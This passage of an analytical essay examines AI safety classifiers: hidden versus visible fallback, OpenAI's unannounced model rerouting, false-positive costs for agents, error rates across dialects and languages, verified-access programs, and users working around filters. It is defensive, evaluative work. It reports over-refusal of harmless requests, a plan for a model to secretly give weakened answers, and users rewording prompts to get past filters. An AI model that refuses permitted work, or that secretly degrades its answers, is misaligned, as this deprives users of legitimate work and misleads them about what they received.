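The argument is plausible because a visible fallback lets an attacker see at once whether an attempt worked. Suppose one rewording in 20 gets past the filter. With visible fallback, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average and knows which one succeeded. With hidden weakening, all 20 answers look complete, so the attacker has to test each one to find the full-strength answer. To make a visible filter equally hard to beat, the developer may have to block more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

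A hidden filter therefore has to make far fewer mistakes to be worth using, because each one does more harm. In the earlier example, a wrong flag wasted 36 minutes without a notice and 2 minutes with one. If a hidden filter and one that shows a notice stopped the same harmful requests, the hidden one would do less harm to harmless users only if it made fewer than one-eighteenth as many mistakes.

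Secrecy also makes the mistakes harder to correct. A user who doesn't know that a filter fired can't report the error to the developer, appeal it or take the request to another model. Outsiders couldn't check whether the hidden safeguard would have made very few mistakes.

Experiments are especially vulnerable when a safeguard weakens answers without telling the user. A researcher might ask Fable 5 to write the code for a new training method, receive a subtly weaker version and conclude that the method doesn't work. Someone comparing several models on AI engineering could mistake the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability. A later correction would not help unless researchers knew which answers to discard.

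Disclosing the policy but not each use of it also casts doubt on answers the filter never touched. Once the system card had described the measure, anyone in the field had reason to suspect every disappointing answer, so the damage could extend well beyond 0.03% of traffic. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work on building models.

Secrecy may also be least effective against its intended targets. A large AI company can run the same task on several models, test the code and notice when Fable 5 does unexpectedly badly, which a student or small laboratory is less able to do. Rivals could also learn what to look for from Anthropic's system card.

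The objections to hiding the safeguard are stronger than those to having it. Lambert thought Anthropic had the right to use visible restrictions and asked why it hadn't built a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, but called the hidden measure a serious mistake. Visible fallback settles the dispute about honesty, but not whether a company should restrict research that might help its competitors.

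### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing notices

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) accompanied the February 5 release of a new model for Codex, the company's programming tool. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Classifiers checked for suspicious activity, and requests they flagged went to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI began this rerouting before its products could notify the affected users.

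On February 12, a paying user described the effect in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Codex had worked normally in the morning but became much slower in the afternoon, and its answers felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model that had answered. The switch happened again after the user had completed OpenAI's identity check.

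In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user copied a passage of company guidance in which OpenAI said it planned to add notices throughout Codex to tell people about the rerouting. Without those notices, users had only ambiguous clues. One person in the thread had found GPT-5.3-Codex itself about three times slower than its predecessor, so users couldn't tell from a slow answer which model had written it.

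The *Ask HN* user didn't describe the work involved, so that case is better evidence of a missing notice than of a false positive. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an article on a blog about Codex, describes a clearer false positive. In April, a user reported being flagged while making routine changes to a program's interface, without making any security-related requests. OpenAI staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. Other users reported being flagged while speeding up a machine-learning model or working on a video downloader.

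The scale of the wrongful rerouting in February is unclear. OpenAI warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. In its later guide for programmers, it expects only "a small portion of traffic" to be affected. Neither document states how many users were affected or what share of flags were wrong.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reports that by April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request. Repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account, including those that contained nothing suspicious.

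A user who suspected OpenAI's February rerouting could confirm it in the logs, which recorded the model that had answered. Under Anthropic's original plan for its hidden safeguard, Fable 5 itself would have written the weakened answer, so checking the model's name would not have exposed the change.

### Pausing for a second check

For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI pauses the answer while an automated system runs an extra check. If the answer passes, it continues; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Codex may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling the user.

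The choice is useful because only the user knows how urgent and difficult the task is. They can take the faster model to rename a variable, or wait if they are hunting an obscure bug.

However, the delay can also affect unrelated work. OpenAI may temporarily check every request from an account after its systems flag many of that account's requests as risky. If each check took 20 seconds, a programmer who made 200 requests a day would spend more than an hour waiting. Further flags can extend the period of checks, so a cluster of false positives can keep slowing harmless work after the original task is finished.

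OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor for its Astra model, which OpenAI has since released. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop an agent from doing something its user didn't authorize. ChatGPT or Codex may then ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. When a program uses the model through the API (the interface for other software), the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the safeguards may interrupt long agent tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

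Users can sensibly review a flag that an agent may have exceeded their instructions. But if a filter flags a user's request as possible attack planning, letting the user approve it would let an attacker approve the attack. Those flags need a different reviewer, which usually means a longer wait or another automated check.

A pause causes little delay only if someone is there to respond. If an agent starts at 6 p.m. and pauses ten minutes later, a user who returns at 8 a.m. has lost almost 14 hours to a review that takes a minute. Stopping the task in the API keeps a program from waiting indefinitely when there may be no one to respond, but it can also throw away unfinished work.

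### Long jobs done by agents

An agent's steps depend on one another, so a wrong flag can cost much more than the step it stops. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of steps, each flag ends the job, and the agent has to start again from the beginning. With a chance *f* of a wrong flag at each step, the expected number of steps needed to finish a job of *n* steps is:

expected steps = ((1 − *f*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *f*

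The table compares this with an agent that saves its progress every 100 steps and restarts from the last save.

| Length of job | Expected steps, starting over each time | Expected steps, saving every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | About 1,300 | About 1,030 |
| 5,000 steps | About 22,400 | About 5,130 |

Saving progress reduces the extra work on the longer job from about 350% to 3%. The figures in both columns hold only if a retry usually succeeds. When it doesn't, the agent needs another way to do the step, help from a person, or a fallback model.

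Fallback keeps the job going, but a weaker model has to finish it. That model takes over a half-finished plan that it might not have produced and may not be able to carry out. If the switch comes at a random point and lasts until the end, the weaker model does half the job on average. Any later failure may look like the stronger model's fault. paddo recalls that many users thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July. An outside benchmarking company took a day to show that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

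Switching to a fallback model can also weaken an agent's security. Paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An operator therefore has to test the fallback model on the agent's job too, especially if the agent can send messages or change files.

Stopping may be better than falling back to another model when consistency matters. A company that wants 10,000 contracts summarized to the same standard might prefer 9,900 summaries and a list of 100 failures to a complete set from two models. Anthropic's API blocks flagged Fable 5 requests by default and lets developers turn on fallback. In some of Anthropic's other interfaces, fallback is automatic and developers can't turn it off.

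Masking can corrupt stored data. If a leak filter replaces a customer's phone number with {PHONE} and an agent copies the result into a database, the label may overwrite the real number. The program running the agent should check filtered answers for labels before the agent saves them, and block the save if it finds any.

### What a notice and a log entry should contain

A user needs to know that a filter fired, which filter it was, what it changed, and how to contest the decision. The operator needs the same information in more detail.

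| Information | Notice to the user | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| That a filter fired | A plain statement beside the answer | Request number, date, time and time zone |
| Which filter | Its subject, such as biology or personal data | Name and version of the filter, its score and the threshold |
| What changed | The model that answered, or the place where text is missing | Model requested, model used, action taken and step of the job |
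| How to contest it | A link that attaches the request number | The complaint, the reviewer's decision and any correction |

For a biology question, the notice might read: "Our biology filter flagged this question, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5. Report a mistake." This gives an attacker little more information than the visible fallback does. The filter's score or the exact phrase that triggered it would help an attacker much more, so those belong in the log. A notice from a leak filter should name only the type of information removed, because "We removed Maria Lopez's medical record" would disclose something private.

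OpenAI's messages for GPT-5.6 meet only part of this standard. They tell the user that a check is running or that the content can't be shown, but not whether the concern is cybersecurity or biology. The older wording named the subject, although "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" could sound like an accusation. OpenAI's help page explains that a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules, but that explanation would be better in the notice.

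OpenAI asks users who want to contest repeated blocks to send the exact message, the model and product, the time and time zone, the request number if they have one, and a short description of the task without sensitive data. A product could fill in everything except the description automatically. Users can also give an answer a thumbs-down, but this doesn't immediately lift checks on an account.

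The notice also has to reach the person who relies on the answer. Anthropic's apps tell users directly when Fable 5 falls back to another model, but the API sends that information to the developer's program, which may never display it. A company that turns on automatic fallback and ignores the notice can give its customers worse answers without telling them, even though Anthropic reported the switch correctly. When an agent is doing a long task, a notice at step 400 is easy to miss, so the final report should list every step that a filter stopped or changed and name the model that completed it.

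## Checking which users bear the errors

A single false-positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless exchanges, and biologists send 1% of all harmless exchanges. The filter could be flagging one in ten of the biologists' harmless exchanges and none of anyone else's. An operator has to calculate the error rate for each group separately to detect this.

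### Splitting the error rate by group

The operator first has to decide which group each exchange belongs to, which is easier for some groupings than others.

| Grouping | How to sort exchanges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work | By the subject of the request or the customer's industry | A novelist may ask about poisons, and a toxicologist about tax |
| Language | With automatic language detection | People mix languages or write one in another's script |
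| Dialect | With test prompts written in two dialects | Guessing a real user's dialect is unreliable and intrusive |
| Account type | From billing and API records | One API account may serve thousands of people |

A random sample of all traffic contains few exchanges from small groups, so each group needs its own sample. The next table shows how many harmless exchanges each sample needs for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that one group's false-positive rate is double another's.

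| Lower rate | Higher rate | Harmless exchanges needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | About 47,000 |

For the last row, reviewers only have to read the flagged exchanges, about 24 in one group and 47 in the other, because almost every unflagged exchange is harmless when harm is rare.

When many groups are compared, one will always come last, even if the true error rates are equal. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. The best and worst results differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language, and 4.6 points with 400.

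To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the operator can shuffle the results among the languages thousands of times and count how often a gap at least that large appears. The shuffle should keep closely related test sentences together, such as those that differ only in the group they mention, because a filter tends to get them all right or all wrong.

The type of account can also determine how many people one error affects. If OpenAI detects suspicious activity, it may suspend a whole organization's access to its specialized cybersecurity models, unless the organization sends a separate identifier for each user. With identifiers, it may suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Suppose 500 people share an account, and each has a 0.1% chance per week of wrongly triggering a suspension. With identifiers, one person loses access every two weeks on average. Without them,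 there is a 39% chance each week that all 500 people lose access.

### Equal error rates, unequal precision

A filter can have the same error rates for two groups, yet its flags can be much less reliable for one of them. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and catches 90% of harmful ones in both groups. Each group sends 100,000 exchanges, of which 1% are harmful in Group A and 0.1% in Group B. The filter would then flag 900 harmful and 990 harmless exchanges in Group A, compared with 90 harmful and 999 harmless ones in Group B.

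| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless exchanges | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

A harmless request has a 1% chance of being stopped in either group. But a flag is right about half the time in Group A and wrong 11 times out of 12 in Group B. The reason is clearer when precision is written as a ratio of right flags to wrong ones:

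right flags / wrong flags = (recall / false-positive rate) × (harmful exchanges / harmless exchanges)

The first term on the right is 90 for both groups. The second is 1/99 for Group A and 1/999 for Group B, so Group A gets 0.91 correct flags for each wrong one and Group B gets only 0.09.

Changing the recall for Group B can't fix this. To match Group A's precision with 999 wrong flags, the filter would have to catch about 908 harmful exchanges in Group B, which has only 100. The operator could instead equalize precision by cutting Group B's false-positive rate to about 0.1% while keeping its recall at 90%, but the filter would then be about ten times as likely to stop a harmless request from Group A as one from Group B. As long as the filter catches 90% of the harm in Group A and wrongly flags any harmless exchanges, the two groups can't have both equal false-positive rates and equal precision.

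The better measure of fairness depends on what happens after a flag. Equal false-positive rates protect harmless users from being stopped more often because of their group, which matters most when the filter blocks answers. Equal precision protects flagged users from being punished on weaker evidence than others, which matters most when the operator suspends accounts or reports users to the police. Neither measure protects the people who would be hurt by a harmful answer that the filter misses, for whom equal recall is the relevant measure.

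An operator that both blocks answers and suspends accounts can use the same error rates for blocking and add a second check before suspending anyone. If reviewers confirm all correct flags and clear 95% of incorrect ones, precision rises to about 95% in Group A and 64% in Group B. Far fewer harmless users then lose their accounts, though the gap between the groups remains.

### Audits of dialects

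Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that a word list used to filter web text for training language models had removed a disproportionate share of pages in African American English.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) found a similar problem in filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties, keeping the requested picture the same. 2,400 of the original prompts were harmless. The table compares NSFW-T, an open-source filter from 2022, with OpenAI's moderation tool.

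| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

OpenAI's tool flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts, and dialect made almost no difference to that rate, but the tool missed more harmful prompts when they were written in dialect. The effect of dialect depends on the filter, and Jamaican English even lowered NSFW-T's false-positive rate.

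Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were simply reacting to unfamiliar text. They added typing errors to the standard prompts until the prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a language-image model. These errors changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so features of the dialects probably caused the extra flags. But no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, and real users may write differently.

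More varied training data could help. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same type of classifier on standard English alone, its false-positive rates for the other dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, or about 40 examples, the difference fell to 0.1 points. However, the same language model wrote the training and test prompts, so the classifier may have learned that model's writing patterns rather than the dialects.

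Changing the threshold is less likely to help. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier had a higher false-positive rate for African American English than for standard English at every threshold except the extremes.

### Audits of languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. For each language, the test had about 900 harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as those quoting a hateful remark to condemn it, and about 140 hateful sentences without slurs or explicit insults. The table shows the results for two recent safety classifiers in four of the languages.

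| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters flagged harmless text least often in Hindi because they recognized less of the language, and they also missed the most hate in it. One of the other systems, a word list, flagged no Hindi at all because its Hindi entries were in a different script. An operator who looked only at false positives would think both filters treated Hindi speakers best, so error rates for a language need to cover both kinds of mistake.

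Sabadin and colleagues argue that PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers most and protects them poorly. Their evidence for poor protection is much stronger. PolyGuard's false-positive rates differed by 12.3 points between the best and worst languages, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. The gap in missed hate was 39.3 points, compared with 12.7 expected by chance.

A more capable filter may not help the worst-served languages. The researchers measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard model to the 8B version raised the average score from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages. In Arabic, it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on the same sentences.

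The test sentences were deliberately difficult, and both classifiers were built to judge requests to chatbots rather than hate speech, so their error rates in ordinary use could be much lower. All three researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops the kind of behavior-based detection they recommend.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by the developers of an open filter trained in 46 languages, covers requests to chatbots. The table shows how many harmless prompts the filter's two versions flagged.

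| Language group | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% |

The developers compare these rates with the smaller version's false-positive rate of 4.3% in English, which comes from a different test. Every other group's rate looks high against that figure, but when the groups are compared on the same test, only the Southeast Asian and Indic rates are notably high.

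Those two results may also cover fewer languages than their labels suggest. The reported averages match a public test of 17 languages in which Thai is the only Southeast Asian language and Hindi the only Indic one. If the developers used that test, the results don't cover Vietnamese or Bengali, and the filter could perform quite differently in those languages.

HaloGuard's developers at first translated only the harmful training examples, so an early version of the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adding harmless examples in each language reduced the problem. Operators can check for it by running a few hundred ordinary sentences through their guardrail in every language the product supports.

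The labels can also vary by country. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 language settings and uses local AI regulations to define what counts as harmful. Native speakers who judged a sample agreed with the test's labels 81.6% of the time on average. A difference of a few points between two languages could therefore come from the labels rather than the filter.

### Security workers and biologists

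The HaloGuard paper distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A baseline false positive is a flag on ordinary text with no real connection to harm, and it can happen to anyone. A boundary false positive is a flag on a harmless request that shares its subject and vocabulary with harmful ones. People whose jobs involve malware or viruses get far more of these.

Both kinds appeared when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. The Register's report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a session that the filter interrupted after the user typed only "hello!" Other customers complained of being blocked while editing a security architect's resume or working with laboratory management software. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

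Security specialists had similar experiences. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Matt Suiche, another security expert, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Reading a blog post and writing secure code are ordinary defensive tasks, though some of Palmiotti's professional work may fall within what Anthropic meant to block.

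*Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai, who reported that CVEs, the catalogue numbers for publicly known software flaws, often caused a switch to the weaker model. He said this happened significantly more often than Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate". Anthropic's figure was an upper limit on the share of all sessions with any switch, so both accounts can be true. If security workers accounted for 1% of sessions and every one of those sessions had a switch, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

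These accounts show what the filter did in particular cases but not how often it did so, since people whose work went smoothly had little reason to post. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is better evidence of frequency because it measured how often the filter blocked harmless academic questions in each subject. A security team can measure its own false-positive rate by running several hundred harmless requests from its past work through the filter.

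Anthropic largely accepted the criticism. At launch, it described the guardrails as "still stricter than would be ideal." Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch." Anthropic promised fewer false positives in biology and pointed approved researchers to Mythos 5.

Later updates reduced the blocks, but Anthropic still tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, according to its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1. It also advises against using either model for professional biology research or drug development. This advice helps laboratories choose a model, but it also confirms that the remaining errors mainly affect specialists.

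### How verified access changes the calculation

A filter that sees only the text can't tell a defender from an attacker who sends the same request. Verified access gives it more information. Suppose one in 100 people asking for help with an exploit is an attacker, and everyone applies for verification. If the check accepts 90% of defenders and 2% of attackers, only about one in 4,500 accepted users is an attacker. If missing an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly flagging a defender, the filter should block a request when the chance that it comes from an attacker is above about 0.1%. It should therefore block these requests from the public but allow them from verified users.

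About 9% of the people the same check rejects are attackers, compared with 1% before, so an honest researcher who can't prove her identity or employment could face a stricter filter after the program starts. Rejecting her is also a kind of false positive, so the operator should count wrongful rejections by country, profession and type of employer.

### Who can get verified access

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It added more levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI has a separate program for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers."

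Anthropic offers biologists the Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes it as invite-only in September. Applicants may face checks like those Anthropic used in May 2025, when it manually vetted users who wanted an exemption from its classifiers. It examined whether their organization was legitimate, whether they followed Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information.

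| Program | Who qualifies | What they must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organizations, and individuals aged 18 or over with an eligible paid plan | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
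| OpenAI's life science program | Selected institutions with service agreements | Evidence of good governance, biosafety and security | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals, by invitation as of September | Probably checks similar to those of 2025 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

Independent security researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue. Liu writes in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model* that OpenAI's models blocked his security work until he enrolled. But OpenAI doesn't let individuals apply for Red, and Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. An individual who passes every check can therefore still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

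Approval doesn't always change how the filter behaves either. In OpenAI's Codex app, Daybreak is off by default, so an approved user who forgets to turn it on gets the standard refusals. Some safeguards remain even with Red. Companies also can't extend their access to customers, so people using a security product built on OpenAI's models don't benefit from its maker's approval.

Students have a harder time getting access than established professionals. Daybreak excludes anyone under 18, and OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field, which is hard to show before starting a career. In biology, students and independent researchers usually need an institution to sponsor them. A June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *mythos the rise of agi*, argued that biology "should not be limited to the companies that can pay for it." Daybreak requires a paid plan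 and a security key, which excludes some people, and OpenAI says a purchase doesn't guarantee access.

Verification also can't help someone in a country where the developer doesn't offer its service. When the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for a set of US organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A qualified laboratory outside the US could therefore have had to wait for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

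OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and work checks won't prevent all misuse of verified access, and an attacker could steal an approved account. The required security key makes theft harder. These requirements also make people give up some privacy and convenience to do harmless work.

### Who gains and who pays

The people who gain most from a strict filter may never use the product. If the filter prevents a biological attack, the potential victims benefit, while the biologists whose questions it blocked bear much of the burden. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Potential victims can't complain that a threshold is too loose, so a developer that listened only to its customers would give the safety of those potential victims too little weight.

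But a strict filter can also harm the public. Patients may wait longer for a treatment if the filter slows drug research, and a hospital may stay vulnerable if its security staff have to use a weaker model. Gidi Cohen, who runs the security company Bonfy.AI, told Mitchell that an earlier Mythos model had turned a published flaw into a working attack in under a day. Fixing a serious flaw found by the model took about two weeks on average. Blocking defenders could lengthen that delay, though nobody has measured by how much.

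| Group | Possible gain from a strict filter | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Fewer attacks | Slower treatments and security fixes |
| The developer | Less risk of causing a disaster or losing permission to sell the model | Lost customers and the expense of verification |
| Most users | Earlier access to a powerful model | An occasional wrong flag |
| Biologists and security workers | The same protection as the public | Frequent wrong flags, or checks to avoid them |
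| Speakers of poorly served languages | Often less protection than others | Wrong flags that no professional credential can prevent |

A guardrail may have to block some harmless biology questions to stop a dangerous one that looks similar. Users whose harmless questions are blocked have a strong claim to a good fallback model, a quick review of mistakes, and a route to verified access that doesn't depend on a large employer. Other errors, such as flagging a Chinese sentence about the weather, protect nobody. An operator can remove such errors without accepting more risk, so it should fix them before weighing one group's safety against another's convenience.

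## Tracking users who work around a filter

When a filter blocks a harmless request, the user usually still has the work to do. She may reword the request, resend it, give up or try another provider. She may also use a personal account at work or run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own computer). The operator's logs record the retries but not what happens on another company's service, so the harm from wrong blocks is greater than the logs show.

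### What chat logs show after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested whether a refusal makes people stop using a chatbot. A language model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, which creates something close to a natural experiment. Kireyev selected conversations that opened with some sign of risky content from logs of 15 models in WildChat and another public collection. He compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt.

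In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and collection with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, for example, the raw gap was 21 points and the adjusted gap only 3, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model does. An operator who compares blocked sessions with all others would attribute much of the 21-point gap to the filter.

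Most users who continued were still pursuing the same request. Excluding empty messages, users retried or rephrased the request in 58% of messages after a refusal and used tactics meant to break the model's rules in another 20%, compared with 6.5% after an answer. More messages after a block can therefore mean persistence rather than satisfaction.

The effect also depends on who is using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky content. Kireyev warns against applying his figures to consumer products, since both samples come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. He studied refusals in general, many of them presumably correct, so his results are stronger evidence that refusals drive people away than that mistaken refusals do.

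Some users keep using a chatbot but ask less of it. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a pilot study that collected users' notes on their chatbot conversations. One participant, frustrated by poor answers, went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well. Another sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about 10% of the model's output was inaccurate. Neither case involved a filter, but a biologist who responds to one by asking only about grammar would look just as satisfied in a log.

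### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offers an explanation for when people stop cooperating with workplace security rules. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow the rules. It concludes that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and to the company, and will put only a limited amount of effort, called the compliance budget, into security.

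The burdens of different security rules add up. If a leak filter wastes ten minutes of someone's day, she may have less patience left for choosing a strong password. Kirlappos (2016), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, notes that a tight deadline can reduce this patience further. He also lists social burdens, such as looking paranoid to colleagues.

Seventeen interviews can reveal people's reasons but not how common they are, and the budget is a way of thinking about effort, not a measured quantity. Later studies were larger. REF 2021, a British record of the effects of academic research, describes interviews with about 100 employees in each of two large organizations. *Comply or die is dead* analyzes 126 employees' reasons for breaking security rules and emphasizes conflict between the rules and their productive work. All of this evidence is self-reported.

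Kirlappos's thesis comes closest to testing the effect of false positives. One company he studied used a filter to block risky websites and keep out unsafe files. Of 30 employees interviewed, eight said it often blocked sites they needed for work. Four of those eight had downloaded the files they needed on a home computer and brought them to work, so the filter never checked them.

Much of the rule-breaking described in the same interviews had nothing to do with false positives. Half of the employees had shared passwords, often because official access took too long. Sixteen used unencrypted memory sticks even though the company supplied encrypted ones. Their reasons included slow ordering, too little storage and a belief that the risk was small.

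### Unapproved AI use at work

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, is the largest academic survey. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. According to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The 44% may include people who misused an approved tool, for example by giving it confidential data, as well as people who used unapproved tools.

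Other surveys give higher figures. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools. The surveys asked different people different questions, and respondents may hide or misremember what they did.

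Records from work devices avoid that problem. Verizon's 2026 breach report uses data from leak-prevention tools. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes its finding that 67% of users reached AI services on corporate devices through non-corporate accounts. The report also counts 45% of employees as regular AI users, "authorized or not". Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), probably overstates this by describing the same 45% as unapproved use. If the 67% applies equally to regular users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI at work through a non-corporate account.

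Using a non-corporate account isn't always forbidden, and these records miss anything done on a personal phone. They also don't show why people chose those accounts, so they can't establish that filters were the reason.

### What administrators do

The people who run a filter can work around its mistakes too. They can add an exception so that the filter ignores a specific case, such as a known format for order numbers. They can also raise the threshold, ignore the alerts or switch the filter off.

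Exceptions tend to outlast the problem that prompted them. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Exceptions lasted about as long whether or not other rules covered the same type of attack.

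Adding an exception stops unwanted alerts immediately, but removing one requires finding out why it exists and whether anyone still needs it. These were security rules rather than leak filters, and some of the old exceptions may still be justified. But the same incentives apply to a leak filter, so each exception should have a recorded reason, an owner and an expiry date. Before renewing an exception, the operator can run the filter without it in detect mode and count what the filter would flag.

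Staff often ignore alerts from filters that report suspected leaks instead of blocking them. Thiemann, Marsh and Lundell (2025) found in an industry research brief, *Organizations Struggle to Manage Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Alert Noise*, that security teams often lack the time to go through these alerts or the context to judge them. An academic study by Faiz and colleagues found that 852 of 8,117 incidents from a British telecoms company's email filter were real data loss, according to *Why Most DLP Alerts Go Uninvestigated* (2026), an article by the vendor Prophet Security. Reviewers therefore faced more than eight false alarms for each real leak.

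*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines a useful measure of this problem, the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. It can matter more than the filter's own recall. Suppose a company has 100 real leaks a week and staff can read 200 alerts:

| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
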